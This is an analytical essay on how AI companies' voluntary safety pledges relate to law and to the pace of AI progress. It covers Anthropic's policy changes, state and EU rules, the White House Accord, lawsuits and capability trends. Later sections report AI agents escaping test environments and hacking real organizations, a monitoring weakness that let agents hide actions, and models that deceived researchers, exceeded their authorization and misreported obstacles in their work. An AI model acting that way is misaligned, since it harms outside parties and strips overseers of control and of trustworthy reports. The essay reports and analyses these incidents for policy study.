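Anthropic had revised its policy four more times by July 2026. Some changes gave outsiders more power. Since April the Trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. In July Anthropic promised to disclose when it removes information from a public report, but it also dropped its promise to show the complete version to all staff with regular clearance. It now has to show that version to at least 200 employees.

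Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research twice. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), from April, a model could cross the threshold by doubling the pace of AI progress Anthropic would expect without AI's help. In July, Anthropic added that progress must also be twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much. For example, suppose effective computing power used to multiply by nine each year, but progress has become harder and it would now only triple without AI's help. If AI brings the yearly factor back to nine, it has doubled the pace, because tripling for two years also gives nine. This could have crossed the April threshold but not the July one, which would have required a yearly factor of 81.

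Anthropic explained that it wanted the threshold to mark the point where AI progress starts to speed up further progress, and a steady pace does not show that this is happening. That definition makes sense, but Anthropic's promises to delay depend on the same threshold, so a higher threshold also makes those promises less likely to apply.

Anthropic was still using the policy in the autumn. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary in Swedish, cites a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of the policy shortly before its stock market listing. Even if that part was the threshold for automated research, Anthropic would not have to delay development unless one of the promises about rivals also applied.

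### A ratchet for finished work

Version 3.0 is important evidence against supporters of the wedge argument, who expect a public goal to be hard to take back. The company most identified with safety withdrew its most demanding promise and doesn't seem to have lost much by doing so. Its stock market listing went ahead nine months later.

After readers complained about unclear wording, Anthropic specified in April that it might pause even when the policy didn't require it to. This was a small concession, because a company is always free to pause. Habryka could embarrass Anthropic by quoting its old promise but had no way to make the company restore it.

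Anthropic kept the safeguards it had already built and withdrew promises about safeguards it had not yet built. This suggests a narrower version of the wedge argument, that a goal becomes hard to reverse once a company has done the work and found it manageable. Karnofsky has moved in this direction. He now puts less hope in companies agreeing that strict rules would be desirable, and more in getting them to adopt useful practices that don't slow them down, which regulators can later require. This approach could produce many worthwhile safeguards, but it excludes any measure that works by slowing companies down.

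Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining in November 2026 came after it had dropped its pause commitment, so the commitment was evidently not necessary for a short delay. It is impossible to know whether the commitment would have produced a longer one, since Anthropic removed it before it could be tested.

Habryka estimates that about 60% of the AI safety community's talent and funding went into testing models and designing commitments based on the results, and that it could have gone into asking governments for direct limits on the computing power used in training. Others in the field dispute his estimate. Karnofsky replies that he has seen almost no political support for such limits, so campaigning for them might have achieved even less. Neither can show what that campaign would have achieved, but the effort put into voluntary commitments is harder to justify now that Anthropic has dropped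 its pause commitment.

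## Whether pledges lead to law or take its place

The work on voluntary commitments would be easier to justify if it had led to laws, because a company can't rewrite a law when a rival pulls ahead. A pledge can help bring about a law by showing legislators that a practice is affordable and giving them a text to copy. But it can also persuade them that companies have the problem under control, or give people who never wanted a law a respectable argument against one.

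Pledges can lead to law and take its place at the same time. If legislators copy only what companies already do, pledges make a law easier to pass but keep it weak.

### How California copied the frameworks

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required large developers to hire outside auditors every year, keep the ability to shut down their models, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, then signed a milder successor, SB 53, a year later (Goodwin, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk*, 2025).

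SB 53 applies mainly to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a frontier safety framework explaining how it sets danger thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside evaluators and protects unreleased model weights. The leading companies' frameworks already covered most of this. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), legislators found that major developers had voluntarily made such frameworks "an industry best practice", but that some developers reported too little to protect the public.

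This is the wedge argument's clearest success. Companies wrote policies voluntarily, and legislators cited both the policies and the gaps in them as grounds for a law. Much of the pressure for the law came from outside the companies, as the argument predicts. A bill analysis by the California Legislature (2025) lists three advocacy groups as sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

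The law also goes beyond the frameworks. Developers must follow the frameworks they publish, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and send it regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. But because each developer writes its own framework, it could set its danger thresholds very high, or explain that it seldom uses outside evaluators. It can also weaken the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its pause commitment almost two months after the law took effect.

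Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, after legislators had removed a requirement for outside audits starting in 2030. OpenAI had asked Newsom to count developers as compliant if they signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. That would have let a voluntary commitment replace a state law. Legislators allowed a narrower substitute. A developer can meet the incident-reporting rules by following a federal standard that California considers at least roughly as strict.

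### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had already passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complained that the bill was too broad and that its fines could threaten smaller companies. Industry groups lobbied against it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53 and drop the ban. California's example probably helped New York get a law, but it also gave opponents a milder text to push for.

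OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the law that Hochul signed. But Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, campaigned against the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, when he ran for Congress. A company's public position on a law can therefore differ from the political campaigns its leaders fund.

Illinois then added the audit requirement that California had taken out. Its SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to require an annual independent audit of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The rest of the law closely follows California's and New York's (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), so the audits evidently did not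 make it too controversial to pass.

Anthropic lobbied on the details of the act. The Daily Herald reported that amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the Secure AI Project and the state's emergency agency. Legislators clarified who could be an auditor, what an audit should cover and how to protect proprietary information. They also moved a start date from 2027 to 2028, probably for the audits, since the official summary still says the act takes effect in January 2027. An auditor will mainly check whether a developer complied with the act and with the developer's own framework, and could truthfully report compliance even if that framework was weak.

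The European Union already had a law, the AI Act, when it published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. The Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, and following the Code is one voluntary way to show that they have done so. The Code's safety chapter resembles a company framework, with risk levels and safeguards for each, but it also requires signatories to submit their frameworks and risk reports to regulators and, with some exceptions, to use independent outside evaluators.

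OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code, although Google warned that the rules could slow European AI development. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Code is backed by law, and it drew a commitment to regulators even from Mistral, which by December 2025 still had not published the framework it had voluntarily promised at Seoul.

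Companies may also have borrowed from the Code. It lists harmful manipulation among the main risks, and Google DeepMind added that risk to its framework two months after the Code was published.

| Law or code | Similar to company frameworks | Beyond company frameworks | Largest fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Thresholds, safeguards, security for weights | Duty to follow the framework, incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
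| New York's RAISE Act, as rewritten | Much the same | Incident reports within 72 hours, a state office to oversee developers | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU Code of Practice | Risk levels, safeguards, security for weights | Reports to regulators, outside evaluators in most cases | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same as California's | Annual independent audits, incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

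A fine of a few million dollars is tiny for a company worth hundreds of billions, so the American laws probably rely more on publicity and lawsuits than on fines. Legislators required the kinds of safeguards that companies had found compatible with competing. None of the four laws limits how fast a developer may improve its models, and companies had not adopted such a limit themselves.

### The White House Accord

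The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is the best test of whether a pledge can take the place of a law. Each company made four commitments, in the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026):

1. Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and stop them from hacking other systems.
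2. Give an internal team the power to check that these controls work.
3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them too.
4. Appoint an independent committee of the board to receive the results and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

Nobody can enforce these commitments. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, called them voluntary, and Trump said the agreement was "morally" binding, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so a company could choose a lenient auditor and still meet its commitments.

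Much of what the Accord requires was already routine for the leading companies. They tested and monitored their own models, and a committee of OpenAI's board oversaw its safety decisions. Seventeen days before the Accord, Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to admit outside evaluators. The Accord may require more of Nvidia, whose framework had no danger thresholds in late 2025, and of xAI, which the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had given a failing grade that summer.

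The signatories also accepted that it might eventually "make sense to codify these steps" in law. Campaigners can quote this line to any signatory that later opposes such a law. But like OpenAI's promise to assist a rival, it leaves open when that time will come and who will judge that it has.

Trump's presentation of the Accord supports the view that pledges displace law. He called it a "constitution" that companies would use to police themselves. In June he had ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the Accord as a move in the opposite direction. However, earlier in September he had called warnings about AI a "HOAX", so he would probably have resisted a strict law anyway. The Accord may have taken the place of a law, or it may have been the most he would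 accept.

Voluntary pledges did not end demands for regulation. In October, CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cited a poll in which eight in ten American adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In November, some members of Congress proposed mandatory security audits, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. These demands fit poorly with the survey experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, in which voluntary programs made people less interested in strict rules. However, the summer's cyberattacks had given the public new reasons to want such rules.

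The Accord became more specific in early December, when officials met the companies to discuss carrying it out. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports the deadlines the White House listed. By 31 December, the companies are to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a process for their internal controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same date. A federal task force should report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February. After 31 December, outsiders can ask each company who its auditor is, but the White House announced no penalty for missing the deadlines.

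### Legal force for voluntary statements

A company can face legal consequences for a voluntary statement even without new legislation. American consumer law forbids businesses to mislead customers about things that affect their decisions. A company usually doesn't have to describe its safety practices, but any description it gives must be accurate. Courts can judge a claim about current practice, such as "we monitor every test", more easily than a hope for the future.

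California used this approach when it sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experimental tests ran under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). He also alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance by endangering public safety, a claim that doesn't depend on what the company promised. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

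OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem that every major AI company had found. It said it had published detailed reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations. The state also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*).

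Bonta's case rests on the state's general business law and public nuisance law, neither of which depends on SB 53. SB 53 might have been harder to use. The attack is not known to have killed or injured anyone, and the damage appears to have been far below SB 53's billion-dollar threshold for catastrophe. The attack would probably count as a critical safety incident only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls and so materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

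Other states have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on its users. Florida accused the company and Altman of hiding serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings, according to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office. Eight states filed similar consumer protection cases in October.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal law against unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating the whole industry. On 14 October it demanded documents on safety incidents and safeguards from Anthropic and OpenAI. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the FTC also asked for marketing materials, which would help it compare what the companies told customers with what they did. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.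 By 4 November it had announced no legal action against either company and no dates for the testimony, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). The investigation also covers METR, whose evaluators both companies have used.

Under SB 53, California can penalize a developer for breaking the rules in its own published framework, or for making a materially misleading statement about whether it followed them, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework seemed to require. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods.

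This gives a company a reason to keep ambitious promises out of the document that the law covers. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. The law probably doesn't require Anthropic to keep a promise made only in the voluntary policy, although the company still can't mislead the public about how it manages catastrophic risks.

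Contracts can also make a promise enforceable, but usually only by the other party. A hospital or bank could require its AI supplier to follow a safety framework and sue if it didn't. The terms under which Anthropic gives METR access protect METR's right to publish its findings, but probably don't give members of the public a right to demand those findings. If a company sells shares, investors can sue over false statements in its prospectus.

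All of this increases the penalty for breaking a stated goal, which the game theory suggests pledges need. But it also gives companies a reason to say less. Lawyers who read California's complaint may advise other companies to publish fewer details about their testing, or to replace "we will" with "we may". Laws such as SB 53 limit this by requiring every large developer to publish something, but they don't require what it publishes to be ambitious.

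### Antitrust law and an agreed slowdown

A company can slow down alone without an antitrust problem, but agreeing with competitors to slow down may break the law. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a joint slowdown, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the companies behind them. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide and argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. As evidence of a deal, they cite rival executives' favorable replies on the day of Amodei's essay and the employee letter from July.

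The plaintiffs argue that competitors may not decide "among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They don't object to caution by individual companies. They have a strong precedent in a 1978 Supreme Court ruling against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the ground that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. But they must prove that an agreement existed, and several executives praising an essay in public may not amount to one.

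Even a weak antitrust case can discourage talks, because companies that lose may have to pay three times the damage they caused. The threat mainly affects pledges about pace, which depend most on rivals making the same pledges. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. The Accord's signatories agreed to meet and develop safety standards, but a voluntary statement can't suspend antitrust law, and none of their four commitments concerns pace.

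Antitrust law could also push companies that sincerely want a slowdown to ask Congress for a law. Competitors may generally lobby the government together, and a limit set by Congress on the pace of development would not be a private agreement between them. The lawsuit gives other companies a convenient excuse to do nothing, though it doesn't stop any company from slowing down alone.

### Whether incumbents are writing rules for their rivals

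Some critics suspect that leading companies support safety laws because compliance will be harder for smaller competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation in its own favor. The suspicion is reasonable, because an audit will cost less for a company that already has a framework, a safety team and a relationship with evaluators than for one starting from nothing, and a law modeled on Anthropic's policies will disrupt Anthropic least.

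Defenders of SB 53 can point to the companies it exempts. Its authors wrote that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and the full set of duties applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A smaller company that trains a model above the computing threshold has lighter duties, such as publishing a basic report and disclosing critical incidents. A typical start-up that builds products on someone else's model has none. Illinois also charges developers fees in proportion, according to the Daily Herald.

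Even with the exemptions, the rules could burden smaller rivals. A developer that has just passed $500 million in annual revenue must meet much the same requirements as OpenAI with far less money, and SB 53 states that smaller developers might need additional legislation later. But the companies' lobbying doesn't look like an attempt to burden rivals. OpenAI, Google and Meta fought SB 1047, the strictest of these bills, and Anthropic sought to soften it. If the companies shaped the law to their advantage, they did so mainly by keeping the rules light for themselves.

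## Whether the capabilities race slowed or sped up

The new AI laws don't limit how fast a developer may improve its models, so any slowdown so far would have to come mainly from the companies. Public measures of AI progress don't show a slowdown. Progress sped up in 2024, while companies were writing their first safety frameworks, and had not slowed by September 2026. Safety goals may still have had some effect, because progress might have been even faster without them.

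### Measures of pace since 2023

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines models' results on many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterward. In a later analysis, with data up to 1 September 2026, the group estimates a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024.

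| Date | Safety goals that year | Best index score so far |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | White House commitments, first frameworks from Anthropic and OpenAI | 126 (GPT-4) |
| End of 2024 | Google DeepMind's first framework, promises at Seoul | 143 (o1) |
| End of 2025 | More frameworks, most of them around the Paris summit | 155 (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
| September 2026 | Anthropic drops its pause commitment, rival executives endorse a slowdown | 166 (GPT-6 Astra) |

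The last score comes from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. A model's score can differ by about a point between editions of the index, and Epoch AI also adopted a new statistical method in 2026. Barry (2026) explains the method in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. By November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest scores. The best score would have to be about 169 in early December to stay on trend. Models with high scores can still do poorly at real work. Hong (2026) gave six models some of Epoch AI's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard the group sets for its staff.

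New models also set records more often than they used to. GPT-4 held the top score for almost a year, from March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus narrowly passed it, the longest run according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Between September 2024 and June 2026, a new model took the top score every 53 days on average. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 then held it for twelve weeks, from 9 June until early September, the longest wait for a new record since early 2025. OpenAI's decision to delay parts of Astra's development may have caused some of that wait. But when Astra arrived, its score of 166 was about what the trend predicted for that date, so any slowdown over the summer was no longer visible in the top score.

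METR measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. It calls this length the model's time horizon. Epoch AI found that time horizons began growing 40% faster in October 2024. But METR warned in May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that limit, so the measure can't show whether progress slowed during the pauses later that year.

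Spending has grown quickly too. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to a count by Tom's Hardware after the first quarter. Some of this pays for ordinary cloud services. The companies made these plans before the summer's attacks and the September calls for a slowdown, so the total can't show whether either led them to change those plans.

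### Why faster progress doesn't prove that goals failed

The best score has risen by 14 points a year since 2023, but nobody has observed how fast it would have risen without safety goals. The figures would be the same if safety goals had slowed the rise from 17 points a year or sped it up from 11.

Reasoning models are a more obvious cause of the acceleration. OpenAI released the first of these models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on the index, and on some other measures, sped up when they arrived. Models without this training improved by only about 6 points a year. A technical advance this large could easily hide a modest slowdown caused by safety goals.

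Fast progress may also have led to more safety goals. As models became more capable, companies had more dangers to make promises about, and governments had more reason to ask for those promises. Goals and capabilities would then have grown together even if the goals had no effect on the pace of progress.

OpenAI and Anthropic have some of the most detailed safety frameworks, and they were also ahead on the index in August 2026, when the best models from Meta, xAI and DeepSeek were seven or eight months behind the trend. Safety goals evidently didn't stop OpenAI and Anthropic from leading. But the five companies differ in so many other ways that nobody can calculate from this comparison how much the goals slowed them down.

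### How much progress a short pause costs

At 14 points a year, two weeks of progress come to 14 × 2/52, or about half a point. A two-week pause would set progress back by that much if every leading company stopped all its work and none caught up afterward. A pause at one company that affects only part of its training should have a smaller effect. By the same calculation, Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining could set progress back by at most 1.6 points.

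The index is too imprecise to detect such small changes. Epoch AI's 90% range for a record-setting model in early December is about 165 to 175, and the frontier would have to stop advancing for roughly three months to fall below that range. The steady trend is therefore good evidence that the pauses of 2026 had no large effect, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

A pause could set a company back more than this calculation suggests if the company relies on its best models to help build the next ones, because stopping those models also slows its researchers. The setback could be smaller if the researchers use the time to plan experiments and run them as soon as training resumes.

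### The pauses and the shelved model

AI companies reported four main acts of restraint between August and October 2026, apart from the restricted release of GPT-6 Astra.

| | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Status in December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first pause | Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might be Critical | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, but longer for its largest planned run | Over since August |
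| Anthropic's pause | Probably breaches of three organizations by its models | Higher-risk training environments and external cyber evaluations | Several weeks for the training environments | Probably over |
| OpenAI's second pause | A research model's limited access to the internet | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | Over since 1 October |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor behavior in internal tests | A release planned for October | No new date | Replaced by GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

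OpenAI's first pause was limited. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. Just after the attack, OpenAI had taken a broader step and stopped running frontier models in research clusters if the models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then decided project by project what could safely resume. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra*. OpenAI said the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figures.

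The attack was probably the main cause, since OpenAI began stopping work before it decided on 7 August that Astra might be Critical. But the stated threshold probably made the restrictions broader and longer-lasting, because it imposed stricter requirements on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also links the changes to both the attack and the threshold.

On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its use of some of the riskier environments for reinforcement learning, the simulated settings in which a model practices tasks. A month earlier, it had revealed that its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests. This is the most likely reason for the pause. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a less likely reason, because the company had removed cyber operations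 from it in February. OpenAI's announcement two weeks before Anthropic's disclosure may have put pressure on Anthropic to make the pause public.

OpenAI's second pause followed another incident in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found ways to escape, move between systems and reach the internet, some of which used previously unknown software flaws, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws it found, barred internet access and resumed training.

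OpenAI's framework may also have influenced this decision, since it requires strong safeguards while the company develops a Critical model. But OpenAI had other reasons to stop. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that since July the company has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Any of them might complain to regulators or sue. OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found further weaknesses in a review earlier in 2026, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

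### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which would reportedly have been much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. In tests, the model didn't follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had fallen short in staying within its authorization and in telling users about the work it had done (*OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*, The Citizen).

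This case comes closer than any other to the evidence that would count most against the no-effect argument. Google and Anthropic both released stronger models before OpenAI had a replacement. But Jain referred only to an "extremely high bar" for safety and alignment, which outsiders could not have checked in advance. The thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework cover weapons, cybersecurity and self-improvement, but not whether a model describes its work honestly.

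OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. Few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. OpenAI's agents had already entered US government sites and an Australian health database without permission, and the company had just apologized for how it handled the Australian breach. The test results were probably the decisive reason for waiting, while the earlier incidents made OpenAI less willing to take risks.

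OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks later. It performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, according to passages from OpenAI's safety report that Mowshowitz quotes. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on this problem, which the company calls "blocker deception" and which resembles one of the two faults Jain cited as reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. The public never had access to the shelved model, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reduced the fault or decided to tolerate it. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing tests, which makes its good results less reassuring. After the release, Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the model seemed "pretty misaligned" to him.

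Shelving the model probably delayed OpenAI more than it delayed the frontier. Google released Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, then Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and these models beat GPT-6 Astra on many tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 overtook Gemini 4 Carbon in November on a separate index by Artificial Analysis. Customers could therefore get a better model than GPT-6 Astra without waiting for OpenAI. Google and Anthropic had presumably planned their releases before OpenAI canceled its own, so the releases aren't evidence that rivals sped up in response.

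Canceling a release doesn't necessarily slow research, because a company can keep a model from the public and still use it to help build the next one.

### Companies founded on safety

Some critics believe that safety goals sped up the race considerably. OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence all began with a promise to build advanced AI more carefully than others would. That promise attracted researchers who might have avoided an ordinary technology company, and money from people who shared their fears. The founders argued that they had to build powerful models to learn how to make them safe. OpenAI and Anthropic then needed products to pay for those models, and those products put competitive pressure on established companies.

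OpenAI's history fits this account well. Google had built chatbots before ChatGPT but had been slow to release them, partly because it feared for its reputation, and ChatGPT's success made it hurry. Safety research also made ChatGPT much more useful, because OpenAI researchers who worried about advanced AI had helped develop a way to train models on people's ratings of the models' answers. OpenAI built 10 of the 13 models that led Epoch AI's index between September 2024 and June 2026, Google DeepMind built two, and Anthropic built one.

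Disagreements about safety also created new competitors, as when Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI, and said it would build only a safe superintelligence. It raised $1 billion within three months, and by April 2025 investors valued it at $32 billion, although it had no product. Epoch AI's data up to August 2026 includes no models from Safe Superintelligence, so the company has probably affected the race mainly by competing for researchers and money. Having more competitors can still be dangerous, as it was in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

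The recruiting advantage that supporters of a race to the top cite may also speed up the capabilities race. Amodei says that responsible practices help Anthropic recruit, but many of those recruits presumably help it build more capable models. But this argument applies better to a company's founding mission than to a specific goal such as the ASL-3 standard, because OpenAI and Anthropic were already competing before either had a frontier safety framework.

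### Whether others would have built the same systems

Defenders of these companies reply that others would have built the same systems with less care. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and Google had far more money and computing power than any start-up. Several other companies have since come close to the frontier.

In Epoch AI's data, the best score in mid-August 2026 was 162. The best from any company other than OpenAI and Anthropic was 157, for Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot. At 14 points a year, that gap is roughly four to five months of progress. If OpenAI and Anthropic had both stopped that day, other companies might have caught up by early 2027, assuming they could keep up their pace without the leaders to learn from.

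This supports the reply better for the present than for the past. Moonshot and Google could study OpenAI's products, and they invested in a market that ChatGPT had helped create. Without OpenAI, the same systems might have arrived years later. But OpenAI's researchers might have made many of the same discoveries elsewhere, perhaps at Google.

Whether other companies would have been less careful depends on which ones took the lead. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers graded OpenAI and Anthropic well above Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, but Google DeepMind was only slightly behind OpenAI. If Google had led the field, safeguards might have been fairly similar and fewer companies might have been racing, but safeguards would probably have been weaker under Meta or DeepSeek. Without Anthropic, the field would also have lacked the first frontier safety framework.

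The benefit of safety-focused companies' extra care also has to outweigh the time lost if they sped up the race. If they brought powerful models forward by a year or two, they used up the extra time that Amodei now wants. He would probably answer that a year is more useful now than it was in 2023, because there are more capable models to study.
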